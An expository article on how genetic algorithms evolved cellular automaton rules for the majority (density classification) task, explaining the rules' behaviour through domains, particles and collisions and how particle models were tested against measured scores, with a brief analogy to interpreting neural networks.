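# Why fully transparent local rules can still hide the logic of global behaviour

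## Cellular automata and the rules evolved for a majority task

A cellular automaton is a collection of identical cells, usually in a row or a grid. Each cell holds one of a few possible states, and all the cells update together in steps, under one shared rule that refers only to a cell's close neighbours. John von Neumann, one of their inventors, came to cellular automata in the 1940s and 1950s while asking what a machine needs to reproduce itself. John Conway's Game of Life later became the best-known example. Scientists have used cellular automata to model fluid flow, earthquakes and road traffic.

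Cellular automata also appeal to people interested in explanation because they have no hidden parts. The rule often fits on a line or two, anyone can inspect the state of any cell at any step, and a computer can repeat a run exactly. Whether a person who has all of this also understands how the system as a whole does what it does is a separate question. In the 1990s, a group at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico, ran a series of experiments that made this question concrete.

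### One step by hand

The vocabulary here follows *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996). The cells form a row, and each holds a 0 or a 1. The row closes into a ring, so the last cell is the left neighbour of the first. The configuration is the states of all the cells at one time step. A cell's neighbourhood is the cell itself and a fixed number of cells on either side. The rule table gives the middle cell's next state for each possible pattern of states in a neighbourhood.

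With one neighbour on each side there are eight possible neighbourhoods, so a rule table has eight entries. One such table makes each cell adopt the majority state among the three cells in its neighbourhood. Henryk Fukś prints it in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (1997):

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
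| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ring of nine cells starts in the configuration 011010001. All the cells change at once, so every lookup uses this configuration. The first cell holds a 0. Its left neighbour, round the ring, is the last cell, which holds a 1, and its right neighbour also holds a 1. Its neighbourhood is therefore 101, and the table gives 1. The second, third and fourth cells have the neighbourhoods 011, 110 and 101, which also give 1. The last five have 010, 100, 000, 001 and 010, which all give 0. The new configuration is 111100000.

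Applying the table a second time changes nothing. The four 1s and the five 0s stay where they are for good.

The Santa Fe experiments used cells with three neighbours on each side, so each neighbourhood had seven cells and 2^7 = 128 possible patterns. A rule table lists an output of 0 or 1 for each pattern, which allows 2^128 tables, or about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to try one by one. The group wanted the smallest neighbourhoods that would give interesting results, but smaller ones had performed poorly. None of the 256 rules with one neighbour on each side did better than chance on the task described below. With two neighbours on each side, the best rule from 300 searches was right about 58 per cent of the time on a short row and no better than chance on longer ones.

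### The majority task

The majority task, called density classification in research papers, starts with a ring of 149 cells in any configuration of 0s and 1s. If there are more 1s than 0s, every cell should be in state 1 within 298 steps, twice the length of the ring, and stay there. Otherwise every cell should end in state 0. The odd number of cells rules out ties.

An ordinary program would count the 1s and check whether they outnumber the 0s. A single cell cannot store that count, because counting to 149 takes eight bits and a cell holds one. A cell can also influence only cells within three places of it in one step, so no cell's state can depend on the whole starting configuration until 25 steps have passed.

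An obvious first attempt is to have each cell copy the majority of its own seven-cell neighbourhood, in the hope that the local majorities will add up to the global one. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested this rule on 10,000 random starting configurations at each of three row lengths, and it scored zero at all three. It fails for the same reason that the nine-cell example froze. Where a long run of 1s meets a long run of 0s, the last 1 has four 1s in its neighbourhood (itself and the three cells behind it) and three 0s, so it remains a 1. By symmetry, the first 0 remains a 0. The border never moves, and the row settles into stripes. The rule would get a very lopsided start right, such as a single 1 among 148 0s, but random starts are almost never like that, and the scoring gave no credit for a row that was mostly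 correct.

The same local rule can succeed when the cells are connected differently. In *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which cells need not read their immediate neighbours. If every cell reads every other, local majority gives the right answer in one step. It also works if one cell reads the whole network and each of the others copies the cell before it, because the correct answer then passes down the line. They also found less trivial solutions in which no cell reads the entire network, but did not know whether any family of solutions keeps the number of inputs per cell bounded as the network grows. The rule "copy your local majority" therefore scores zero on one arrangement of cells and is perfect on another, so a reader who had only the rule would not know which result to expect.

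Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no local two-state rule performs the majority task perfectly on rings of every length. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof that also covers rules involving chance, and its main idea needs only arithmetic.

Suppose that a perfect rule with three neighbours on each side sometimes changes the number of 1s. Say it turns some ring of nine cells with five 1s into a ring with six. Twenty copies of those nine cells, laid end to end and joined into a ring with 21 extra 0s, make 201 cells. This ring has 100 1s and 101 0s, so the right answer is all 0s. Applying the rule once adds a 1 to each copy, except that up to six cells at the two ends of the chain may come out differently because their neighbourhoods reach into the extra 0s. The ring now has at least 114 1s, which is a majority.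 A perfect rule must therefore take it to all 1s, which is the wrong answer for the original ring. A similar construction deals with the other cases, so a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s. But then it could never turn a mixed row into a uniform one, as the task requires.

Balbi and colleagues cite a still simpler proof from 2024. The theorem establishes that no single rule can be perfect for rows of every length, but not how well an imperfect rule can do. It also depends on the exact form of the task. Fukś showed that applying two rules in succession always gives the right answer. The second is the three-cell majority rule above, but something outside the row has to count the steps and switch the rules.

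### The search for good rules

The physicist Norman Packard had the idea of evolving rules for this task, and in 1988 he used it to test a hypothesis of Chris Langton's. Langton had proposed that cellular automata capable of complex computation lie near a transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour, and that the fraction of 1s among a rule's outputs indicates roughly where the rule falls. For rules with seven-cell neighbourhoods, Packard placed the transition at fractions of about 0.25 and 0.80. His evolved rules clustered near those values, and he took this as evidence that evolution favours rules near the transition, or "edge of chaos".

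Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated Packard's experiment as closely as they could without knowing all his settings, and got very different results. They also gave a reason to expect good rules to lie far from both of Packard's critical values. The majority task treats 0 and 1 alike. If a rule has more 0s than 1s among its outputs, it will reduce the number of 1s in some configurations where 1s are the majority, and may leave them with a majority of 0s. The same holds in reverse for a rule with too many 1s. About half of a good rule's outputs should therefore be 1s. These findings weakened the original hypothesis, at least as tested on this task. The experimental method and the odd behaviour of some of the rules it produced proved more lasting.

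Crutchfield and colleagues describe the later and larger version of the search. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, which worked in the following way:

1. The computer generated 100 random rule tables, each a string of 128 bits.
2. It generated 100 starting configurations of 149 cells and ran every rule on every configuration for at most 298 steps. A rule's fitness was the share of configurations that it classified correctly.
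3. It copied the 20 fittest rules unchanged into the next generation.
4. It made the other 80 by crossover: it took two of the best 20 at random, cut both strings at the same random point and exchanged the pieces. It then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.016, or about two bits per rule.
5. It drew 100 new starting configurations and began again, for 100 generations in all.

One run therefore examined about 8,000 rules out of the 3.4 × 10^38.

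The search's success depended heavily on the starting configurations used to test the rules. If each cell's state comes from a fair coin flip, the numbers of 0s and 1s typically differ by only about ten in 149 cells, and these near-ties are the hardest cases. When the group used such configurations, the algorithm very rarely found good rules, because almost none of the rules in the early generations did well on them. The group switched to configurations whose proportion of 1s was spread evenly from zero to one, many of which are easy. This helped early on, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in their 1996 review that it hurt later, because the easy cases could not be used to distinguish good rules from better ones once the rules had improved.

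For the final test, the group again used starting configurations with each cell set by a coin flip. A rule's performance is the share of 10,000 such configurations that it classifies correctly, so it is a harsher measure than the fitness used in the search.

### Three outcomes

The group ran the search 300 times with different random numbers. They described the resulting rules by "strategy", which here means only how a rule gets the whole row to an answer. In 11 runs, the best rules took almost every configuration to the same answer, always all 0s or always all 1s, and so were right half the time. In 280 runs, the search ended with rules that expand blocks. The remaining 9 runs produced rules whose strategy uses particles, which are boundaries between patterned regions. These boundaries travel along the row and collide.

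Crutchfield and colleagues report the scores below for two examples of each outcome. The column of 1s is a count from their printed rule tables.

| Rule | Outputs equal to 1, of 128 | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority (designed by hand) | 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Almost always all 0s | 43 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Almost always all 1s | 75 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
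| Expands blocks of 0s | 73 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Expands blocks of 1s | 54 | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle rule, first example | 63 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle rule, second example | 68 | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

If the starting configuration contains a run of eight or more 0s, the block-expanding rule that scores 0.656 grows that run until it fills the ring. Otherwise, the row goes to all 1s. The rule relies on the fact that long runs of 0s are more common in rows where 0s are in the majority. Rules of this type were right about nine times in ten during the search, which used many lopsided configurations, but they are much less reliable on near-ties.

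On longer rows the rule fails almost completely. By a rough calculation, a ring of 149 random cells contains a run of at least eight 0s about one time in four. A ring of 999 contains one about six times in seven, whichever state is in the majority, because there are more places for a run to occur. The rule then answers "all 0s" for most configurations of either kind, and its score falls to 0.504, barely better than chance. The strategy the search found depends on how often such runs occur in rows of 149 cells. The rule never combines information from distant parts of the row, since a single chance run of 0s is enough to settle the answer.

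The first particle rule's score falls much less, from 0.775 on 149 cells to 0.728 on 999, although the search never tested any rule on a row longer than 149. This is the best evidence in these scores that the rule does something closer to comparing the amounts of 0 and 1 across the whole ring. The second particle rule scores nearly as well on 149 cells but drops to 0.641 on 999, so the label "particle rule" doesn't guarantee that a rule will work as well on longer rows. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the drop to an asymmetry in the speeds at which the rule's boundaries move.

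Of the 300 runs, 280 stopped at this crude solution. In *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1994) traced much of this to the symmetry between 0 and 1. A rule that breaks this symmetry, by defaulting to one state and expanding the other, gains fitness early in a run. Its descendants then fill the population, and the asymmetry that helped them at first keeps the search from reaching better, more symmetrical strategies.

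By the time Crutchfield and colleagues wrote, other groups had reached higher scores, 0.828 with a much larger search and 0.863 by letting the test configurations evolve alongside the rules. Crutchfield and colleagues thought that about 0.85 was probably close to the ceiling for rules of this size, but Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, reported a few thousand rules better than the previous best. One of these, from 2008, classifies about 88.99 per cent of configurations correctly on 149 cells. Cardoso and Balbi, in *Explorando o uso de regras de correspondência condicional na busca evolutiva*, describe it as probably the best rule known.

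Small gaps between published scores deserve some caution. In *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV*, Mendonça and Simões (2018) warn that scores from separate papers are not directly comparable, because researchers have used different row lengths, samples of configurations and ways of measuring. The scores in the table above can be compared safely because one group produced them all using one procedure.

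### The best particle rule in print

This is the complete rule table of the particle rule that scores 0.775:

**0504058605000F77 037755877BFFB77F**

The notation is hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits. The 128 bits give the outputs for the neighbourhoods in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111. The first digit, 0, is 0000 in binary, so the first four neighbourhoods all give 0. The second digit, 5, is 0101, so 0000100 gives 0, 0000101 gives 1, 0000110 gives 0 and 0000111 gives 1. The other thirty digits work the same way. These bits are the automaton's complete rule, and a reader could use them to work out any run by hand, given enough time.

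Some of the rule's behaviour is easy to read from the line itself. The first bit is 0 and the last is 1, so rows of all 0s and all 1s stay unchanged, as the task demands. Of the 128 outputs, 63 are 1s, very close to the half expected of a good rule from the symmetry argument. But the count is a poor guide to what a rule does. The local majority rule has exactly 64 1s and scores zero. One of the block-expanding rules has 73, and one of the rules that almost always answer "all 1s" has 75.

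The line agrees with the table for local majority on 93 of the 128 entries. Changing the other 35 turns a rule that never succeeds on a random configuration into one that succeeds more than three times in four, yet those entries contain only seven-cell patterns and outputs, with no boundaries, speeds or comparisons of sizes. Changing even a couple of entries can affect performance. The 1996 review prints another particle rule whose table differs from this one only in the outputs for 0011111 and 1011101, and that rule scores 0.769 on 149 cells and 0.714 on 999. It is hard to see how anyone could predict from those two entries even whether the score would rise or fall.

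In that review, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the computation an evolved automaton performs depends on its overall behaviour in space and time, and is "almost always impossible to extract from the bits of the rule table". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a simulation extracts the whole behaviour from those bits alone. It is much more plausible as a claim about what people can learn from looking at the table without running the rule. The group itself ran the rules and studied the patterns that formed.

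Artificial neural networks also consist of simple parts that are open to inspection. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, which serves as input to other units. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed during use, as a rule table does. The activations change with every input, as a cellular automaton's configurations change with every start. Anyone who has the network's files can print all the weights and record all the activations, and sometimes that is enough to understand how the network works. Crutchfield and colleagues note that the majority task is trivial for a small network in which every cell feeds one output unit. If all 149 connections have a weight of 1 and the output unit switches on when the sum passes 74.5, it is plain from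 the weights how the network works. But a large language model has billions of weights, set by training rather than by a designer who could say what each is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain such a network's behaviour by finding out what its parts compute and how they work together to produce an output.

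## Domains, particles and collisions

Pictures of a cellular automaton's run usually show each configuration as a row of squares, white for 0 and black for 1, with later steps below earlier ones. When Crutchfield and colleagues drew runs of the first particle rule (which scores 0.775) this way, the random starting row soon turned into large patches of solid white, solid black and checkerboard. The edges ran straight down the page or at a fixed slant until they met. The group explained the rule in terms of these patches and edges, so they needed a definition of a patch that did not depend on what a viewer noticed.

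### What counts as a domain

The group took its definition from computational mechanics, a set of methods for finding structure in the behaviour of physical systems, which Crutchfield and Hanson had adapted to cellular automata. A domain is a set of patterns that meets two conditions:

1. The rule maps the set to itself. If a row belongs to the set, so does the row that follows it, or at least the row a fixed number of steps later.
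2. The pattern can occur anywhere. No place in the row is special.

The pattern must also be simple enough for a machine with a small, fixed memory to recognise it while reading one cell at a time.

Solid white and solid black are domains of the first particle rule because it leaves uniform rows unchanged. The checkerboard is also a domain because of two entries in the rule table, which give 0 for 0101010 and 1 for 1010101. Every cell in a checkerboard therefore changes state at each step, which produces the same pattern shifted by one cell.

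*Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) describes a guess-and-check method for finding a rule's domains, since no general formula produces them. A computer lists candidate patterns, starting with the simplest. For each pattern, it applies the rule to the set of all rows that fit and checks whether the result is the same set. The test is exact, though it can take a lot of computing.

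Once the domains are known, a program can filter them out. Crutchfield and Hanson (1993), in *Turbulent Pattern Bases for Cellular Automata*, showed how to construct such a filter, and Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, give a simple description of it. The filter reads a configuration from left to right, tracking the current domain and its position in that domain's pattern. As long as each cell fits the pattern, the filter prints white. When a cell breaks the pattern, the filter prints black and switches to another domain, or to another position in the same one. After the filter has processed every row, only the walls between domains remain in the picture. A wall that stays narrow and persists is a particle. Its speed is the distance it covers before its shape repeats, divided by the number of steps this takes.

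### A domain that looks random

Rule 18 is a better test of the formal definition than the first particle rule, whose domains are easy to see. It is one of the "elementary" rules, in which each cell has one neighbour on each side, and its number is its eight outputs read in binary. It gives 1 for the neighbourhoods 001 and 100 and 0 for the other six. From a random start, its behaviour also looks random.

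Most of the row nevertheless follows a pattern in which every other cell is 0 and the cells in between can be either 0 or 1. The rule preserves this pattern. Suppose all cells in odd places are 0. A cell in an even place then has a 0 on each side, so its neighbourhood is 000 or 010, and it becomes 0. A cell in an odd place is already 0, so it becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays 0. After one step the even places are all 0 and the odd places can be either 0 or 1, and the next step swaps them back.

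The particles of rule 18 are the places where this alternation slips. Here is a stretch of sixteen cells, with only 0s beyond it on either side, and the same stretch one step later:

```
0100010100101000
1010100011000100
```

At the left of the first row, the odd-numbered cells are all 0. Reading from the left, the first cell to break this pattern is cell 11, which is a 1. At the right of the row, the even-numbered cells are all 0, and reading from the right, the first cell to break that pattern is cell 8. The particle is the stretch from cell 8 to cell 11, 1001. One step later it becomes 11, in cells 9 and 10. In general, a particle of rule 18 is a pair of 1s with an even number of 0s between them, or none. Inside a domain, the number of 0s between 1s is always odd.

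Sabrié and Törmä (2023), in *Limit dynamics of elementary cellular automaton 18*, explain that rule 18 never creates new particles and that, in typical rows, they disappear only in pairs. Lind conjectured in 1984 that the particles perform random walks between collisions, and Pivato, in *Defect Particle Kinematics in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, credits Eloranta and Nummelin with the proof. According to *Randomized Cellular Automata*, Grassberger found that from a random start the density of particles falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. Nobody had proved this when Sabrié and Törmä wrote, even though rule 18 has only eight entries and one kind of particle. They also found an error in a published proof of the weaker claim that the density eventually falls to zero.

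Inside its domain, rule 18 does the same as the simpler rule 90. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Rule 90 is linear, so the effects of separate 1s can be worked out one at a time and then added, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) shows that every known domain of an elementary rule has a linear description like this. It also gives a rule with two neighbours on each side that has a domain in which it is not linear. This counterexample rules out defining domains from the rule table as the places where a rule acts linearly, and no other definition from the table alone has yet been found.

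### The particle catalogue of the first rule

Three domains can meet in six ways, so the first particle rule has six kinds of boundary. Crutchfield and colleagues gave each a Greek letter. A negative speed means movement to the left.

| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Speed (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | white | black | none: it splits up |
| β (beta) | black | white | 0 |
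| γ (gamma) | white | checkerboard | −1 |
| μ (mu) | checkerboard | black | +1 |
| δ (delta) | checkerboard | white | −3 |
| η (eta) | black | checkerboard | +3 |

The δ and η move as fast as any influence can travel under this rule. The rest of the catalogue lists what happens to the particles:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| α splits | γ and μ, with a growing checkerboard between them |
| β and γ collide | η |
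| μ and β collide | δ |
| η and δ collide | β |
| η catches μ | both vanish, leaving black |
| δ catches γ | both vanish, leaving white |

The collision results are easier to remember by their outer domains. A β has black on its left, and a γ has checkerboard on its right. When they collide, the white region between them disappears, leaving black next to checkerboard, and that boundary is an η. The catalogue leaves out collisions of three particles at once.

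The simplest case is a ring with one white block and one black block. Reading from left to right, the border from white to black is an α and the border from black to white is a β. The α splits into a γ, which moves left through the white block, and a μ, which moves right through the black block. Both move one cell per step and approach the β from opposite sides, so the one with the shorter block to cross arrives first. If the white block is shorter, γ hits β and produces an η, which follows μ around the ring at three times its speed, turning the checkerboard black until it catches μ and the whole ring is black. If the black block is shorter, μ hits β first and produces a δ, which catches γ and leaves the ring white. In both cases, the ring becomes a single colour after twice as many steps as there are cells in the shorter block, which is at most 148 steps on a ring of 149 cells.

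This is what the group means by saying that particles carry information. A β marks a place where the nearby evidence is balanced, because a stretch centred on it contains as many 1s as 0s. An α marks the same kind of tie, and γ and μ carry it outwards. Because they travel at equal speeds, the point halfway between them still marks where the α was. A γ has white beside it and a μ has black, so the time each takes to reach a β measures the width of its block. An η means that white was the narrower block and black is taking over, and a δ means the reverse. These facts are held in each boundary's type, position and arrival time, not in any single cell.

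### The size contest

A random start usually leaves many blocks rather than two, so most contests are between neighbouring blocks. Suppose an α is at position 0, with a white region of width W on its left and a black region of width B on its right. There is a β at the outer edge of each region, so the left β is at −W and the right β is at B. The calculation treats particles as points and collisions as instantaneous.

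1. The α splits at step 0. The γ reaches the left β at step W, and the μ reaches the right β at step B.
2. The first of these collisions sends an η to the right from −W at speed 3. At step t it is at −W + 3(t − W), which equals 3t − 4W.
3. The second sends a δ to the left from B at speed 3. At step t it is at B − 3(t − B), which equals 4B − 3t.
4. The two meet when 3t − 4W = 4B − 3t, so at step t = 2(B + W)/3. Their position is then 2(B − W), and they leave a new β there.

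With W = 30 and B = 36, the γ reaches its β at step 30 and the μ reaches its β at step 36. The η and δ meet at step 44 and leave a β at place 12, so the tie has moved 12 cells to the right of the original α. The black region that ended at −30 now ends at 12, a gain of 42 cells, but it has absorbed the separate black region of 36 cells. Black has gained B − W = 6 cells overall.

The position of the new β reflects which side was ahead and by how much, and the β changes the widths that later particles from further away will have to cross. The evidence around it is again balanced, so the same competition repeats over longer distances until one state fills the ring. Crutchfield and colleagues found that, on 10,000 random starts, the rule took 81 steps on average to finish and 227 at most.

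If one region is more than twice as wide as the other, the contest ends earlier. The η moves faster than the μ ahead of it and catches it when 3t − 4W = t, at step 2W. If B is greater than 2W, this happens before the μ reaches the right β. With W = 30 and B = 70, the η catches the μ at step 60, ten steps before the μ would have reached the β. Both particles vanish, the white region disappears, and the black regions on either side of it merge. If W is greater than 2B, the δ catches the γ at step 2B and white wins.

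### Finding a particle in the rule table

The rule table determines everything in the catalogue, and for β it is possible to see how. In its settled form, a β is a run of 1s, then the two cells 01, then a run of 0s: ...1111 01 0000... Eight neighbourhoods overlap this boundary without lying wholly inside the black or the white. From left to right, their entries are:

| Neighbourhood | 1111110 | 1111101 | 1111010 | 1110100 | 1101000 | 1010000 | 0100000 | 1000000 |
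|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all eight, the output is the same as the middle cell's present state. Nothing changes, so the β stays where it is.

β stays still because a group of entries acts together on one particular arrangement of cells. No single entry specifies that the boundary exists or that its speed is 0, and six of the eight entries aren't specific to β. The first three also operate at the edge of an η, which moves right at full speed, and the last three at the edge of a δ, which moves left at full speed. The other two, 1110100 and 1101000, both go against the local majority, since the first has four 1s and gives 0, and the second has three and gives 1. If the black region meets a checkerboard instead of white, the corresponding neighbourhoods are 1110101 and 1101010, which both give 1, and the boundary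 advances three cells.

The table also shows α splitting up. These are twelve cells around a clean border between white and black, with more of the same on either side:

```
step 0   000000111111
step 1   000001001111
step 2   000000011011
step 3   000000010111
step 4   000000101011
step 5   000001010101
```

The border is irregular for two steps. At step 3 a small piece of checkerboard appears, which then grows by one cell per step at each end. By step 5 the μ is five cells to the right of the original border, but the γ is only one cell to the left of it. The γ will therefore reach its β four steps late, which gives the white region an advantage that the point-particle calculation leaves out.

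The rule favours white. On those 10,000 starts, half with more 0s and half with more 1s, it gave the right answer for 81 per cent of those with more 0s and 74 per cent of those with more 1s. The late γ may be part of the reason, though the untidy first few steps of a run could also favour white.

One of the entries that cause the delay is 0011111, which gives 0. It is also one of the two entries that differ in the close relative printed in the 1996 review. If it gives 1, as it does there, the checkerboard appears after one step and the two particles leave in time with each other. Following the particles therefore shows what this entry does, but its effect on the score is still hard to judge, because the relative, which scores slightly lower, also changes 1011101, an entry used when a μ collides with a β.

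Later researchers tried to measure the information that particles are supposed to carry. One measure, local transfer entropy, is how much a neighbour's state improves a prediction of a cell's next state that already takes into account the cell's own recent past. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation in complex systems* (2008) reports high values along particles, including those of an evolved majority-task rule. The value is zero in a perfectly periodic domain, where a cell's own past is enough to predict its next state. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) gives a similar result for rule 18, whose particles stand out even though its random-looking domain also has significant transfer.

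The result is different for direct cause and effect, which *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) measured as how much a cell's next state changes when an experimenter sets its neighbour's state. The effect was no greater inside moving particles than in the background, because the same rule entries operate in both. This fits the eight entries of β. Particles are useful to someone watching the run and trying to predict it, but the rule treats the cells inside them like any others.

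### Two kinds of error

The first particle rule almost always reaches a uniform row in time, so nearly all its errors are wrong answers rather than failures to answer. Crutchfield and colleagues divide these errors into two kinds, those made before the condensation time and those made after it. The condensation time is the first step at which the row consists only of domains and the boundaries between them, and it varies with the starting row. For an evolved rule with the same three domains, Hordijk and colleagues measured an average condensation time of about 12 steps on 149 cells.

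In the first kind of error, the row condenses into the wrong proportions. In one example, 48 per cent of the starting cells were 1s, so the correct answer was white. By step 8, however, the black regions covered 65 cells and the white ones only 44. The particles then compared these regions correctly, so the final answer was wrong.

The particle catalogue does not cover this early phase, and a comparison with another rule suggests how much that matters. In *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield compared an evolved rule that scored 0.769 with one that Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand for research on reliable computation. The two rules have the same catalogue of domains, particles, speeds and collisions, yet the hand-designed rule scored 0.816, nearly five percentage points higher. Das and colleagues attribute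 the difference partly to asymmetries in the evolved table.

The second kind of error comes from the contests themselves. In the group's example, 52 per cent of the starting cells were 1s, and at step 8 black still led by 65 cells to 61. But some of the black regions were surrounded by white and were cut off, and the resulting white region was large enough to win.

The size contest can make the majority colour lose even when no region is cut off in this way. Suppose a ring of 149 cells condenses into four blocks: 36 black, 30 white, 36 black and 47 white. White is ahead by 77 to 72. The contest worked out above takes place between the white block of 30 and the black block to its right, and ends at step 44 with a β shifted by 12 cells. The particles still travelling now behave as if the ring had one black block of 78 cells and one white block of 71. The γ crossing the white block arrives first,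 and black fills the ring at step 142.

The local contest compared 30 with 36 and also moved six cells from white to black, so white's lead of five became a black lead of seven. In effect, the final comparison counts the difference between the two inner blocks three times, whereas a true count would give every cell the same weight wherever it lies. Errors of this second kind become more common on longer rows, and Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the fall in the rule's score there to them.

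The second particle rule, whose score falls much further, is more prone to such errors. It works in much the same way with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged. It has a striped domain of repeating 011 instead of the checkerboard. The border from white to black is the stable one, β, and the border from black to white splits into γ and μ. But the speeds are uneven. β moves right at 1 cell per step, γ stays still, and μ moves right at 1.5 cells per step.

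Suppose the splitting border has a black region of width B on its left and a white region of width W on its right, with a β at each outer edge. The left β approaches the stationary γ at one cell per step, so the black region lasts for B steps. The μ gains on the right β by half a cell per step, so the white region lasts for 2W steps, as long as a black region twice as wide.

Crutchfield and colleagues show a starting row with 52 per cent 1s that condensed into a block of 85 black cells and a block of 64 white ones. At these speeds the black block lasts about 85 steps, whereas the white one would have lasted 128. White therefore filled the row, by step 165, and the start was wrongly classified. The first particle rule classified the same start correctly.

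The same arithmetic as before shows how strongly the rule favours white. White wins outright whenever its region is wider than the black one, but black wins outright only if its region is more than three times as wide as the white one. In between, the contest leaves a new β, and white's total changes by 2W − B cells, so white gains cells if its region is more than half as wide as the black one. Under the first rule, a state gains cells only if its region is the wider of the two, and wins outright only if it is more than twice as wide as the other.

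The first rule's family did not start with equal speeds either. Das and colleagues traced the run that produced the rule scoring 0.769. In generation 13, the border from black to white moved right at half a cell per step, so black islands took longer to remove than white ones. The border's speed fell to a third of a cell per step in generation 16 and to zero in generation 18. Over those generations, the best rule's fitness rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and then to 0.98, although other changes in behaviour contributed to the first rise. In the run that produced the second particle rule, the speeds were still unequal at the end.

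## How the particle account was tested

Crutchfield and colleagues developed the particle account by studying pictures of runs. An account developed that way can fit every picture and still miss what produces the score. They raised this possibility themselves, asking whether some further processing had gone unnoticed.

In 1998, Hordijk and colleagues tested the particle account on ten evolved rules, five of them for the majority task. They discarded the rule table, let the particles move and collide on their own, and checked whether this gave the right answer as often as the rule did.

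### Running the particles without the rule table

A particle model of a rule combines its particle catalogue with statistics about its rows at the condensation time, when only domains and their boundaries remain. Hordijk and colleagues built and ran each model as follows:

1. They ran the real rule on 10,000 random starts and stopped each run at condensation. A program read each condensed row from left to right and counted how often a domain continued and how often it gave way to each kind of particle.
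2. They turned these counts into probabilities and used them to generate new rows. The program moved across 149 places, choosing at each one whether to continue the current domain or put down a particle.
3. From the particles' positions and speeds, it calculated which two would meet first, and when.
4. It replaced those two with the result listed in the catalogue.
5. It repeated steps 3 and 4 until no particles remained or the time ran out. The domain that filled the ring was the model's answer.

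After generating a row, the program never uses the rule table. In the size contest between regions of 30 and 36 cells, the model computes three collisions, the last at step 44. Applying the rule instead would take 149 lookups per step, or 6,556 over the 44 steps.

The saving depends on five simplifications:

- Everything before condensation matters only through the statistics it leaves behind.
- Particles have no width.
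- No more than two particles can collide at once.
- Collisions take no time, although in real runs they often cause a few steps of disorder.
- Some collisions have more than one possible result, depending on the point each particle has reached in its repeating cycle. The model picks a result at random, using frequencies counted in real runs.

The majority task adds a difficulty, because the right answer depends on the starting row and the generated rows don't come from one. An earlier version of the model, described in *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1996), dealt with this by keeping separate statistics for starting rows with more 0s and those with more 1s.

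### Measured and predicted scores

The five majority-task rules come from successive stages of one run of the genetic algorithm. Each rule's score is an average over ten sets of 10,000 starts, and the model's scores are averages over ten sets of 10,000 generated rows.

| Rule | Measured performance | Predicted performance | Average condensation time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 10 |
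| Generation 13 | 0.5145 | 0.5291 | 15 |
| Between 13 and 18 | 0.5487 | 0.5405 | 34 |
| Generation 18 | 0.6923 | 0.7447 | 29 |
| Final | 0.7702 | 0.7689 | 12 |

The final rule differs from the first particle rule in only two table entries. Its measured and predicted scores differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, less than the usual variation between sets of 10,000 starts. For the first particle rule, Crutchfield and colleagues report measured and predicted scores that are both 0.775.

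The 1996 version of the model did not achieve this agreement. It placed particles of each kind in the row in realistic numbers but at random positions, and it predicted 0.5904 for the same final rule. Hordijk and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the loss of realistic distances between particles. The distance between two particles is the width of the domain between them, and the rule works by comparing those widths. Random placement leaves almost no meaningful widths to compare, so the model does little better than chance. The 1998 version kept realistic spacing and eliminated the discrepancy.

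The model's largest error is for the generation-18 rule, where it predicted 0.7447 against a measured 0.6923. Crutchfield and colleagues traced this to a long-lived pattern that eventually dies out and is missing from the catalogue. When a run includes this pattern, the program places condensation too late. The model then covers only the last stage of the run, which it predicts correctly, so its overall prediction is too high.

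That explanation is plausible, but for the generation-18 rule the 1996 version predicted 0.6675, which is closer to the actual score than the improved model's prediction. A cruder model can come closer if its errors happen to cancel, so one matching score is weak evidence about mechanism. The scores are also averages, and a generated row corresponds to no particular start, so these comparisons cannot show whether a model fails on the same starts as the rule.

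### A second task

The other five rules perform the synchronisation task. From any starting state, the whole row must end up flashing permanently, with every cell 0 at one step and 1 at the next. Two table entries are enough to keep a uniform row flashing, as long as 0000000 gives 1 and 1111111 gives 0. The task is difficult because distant regions begin flashing out of step with each other.

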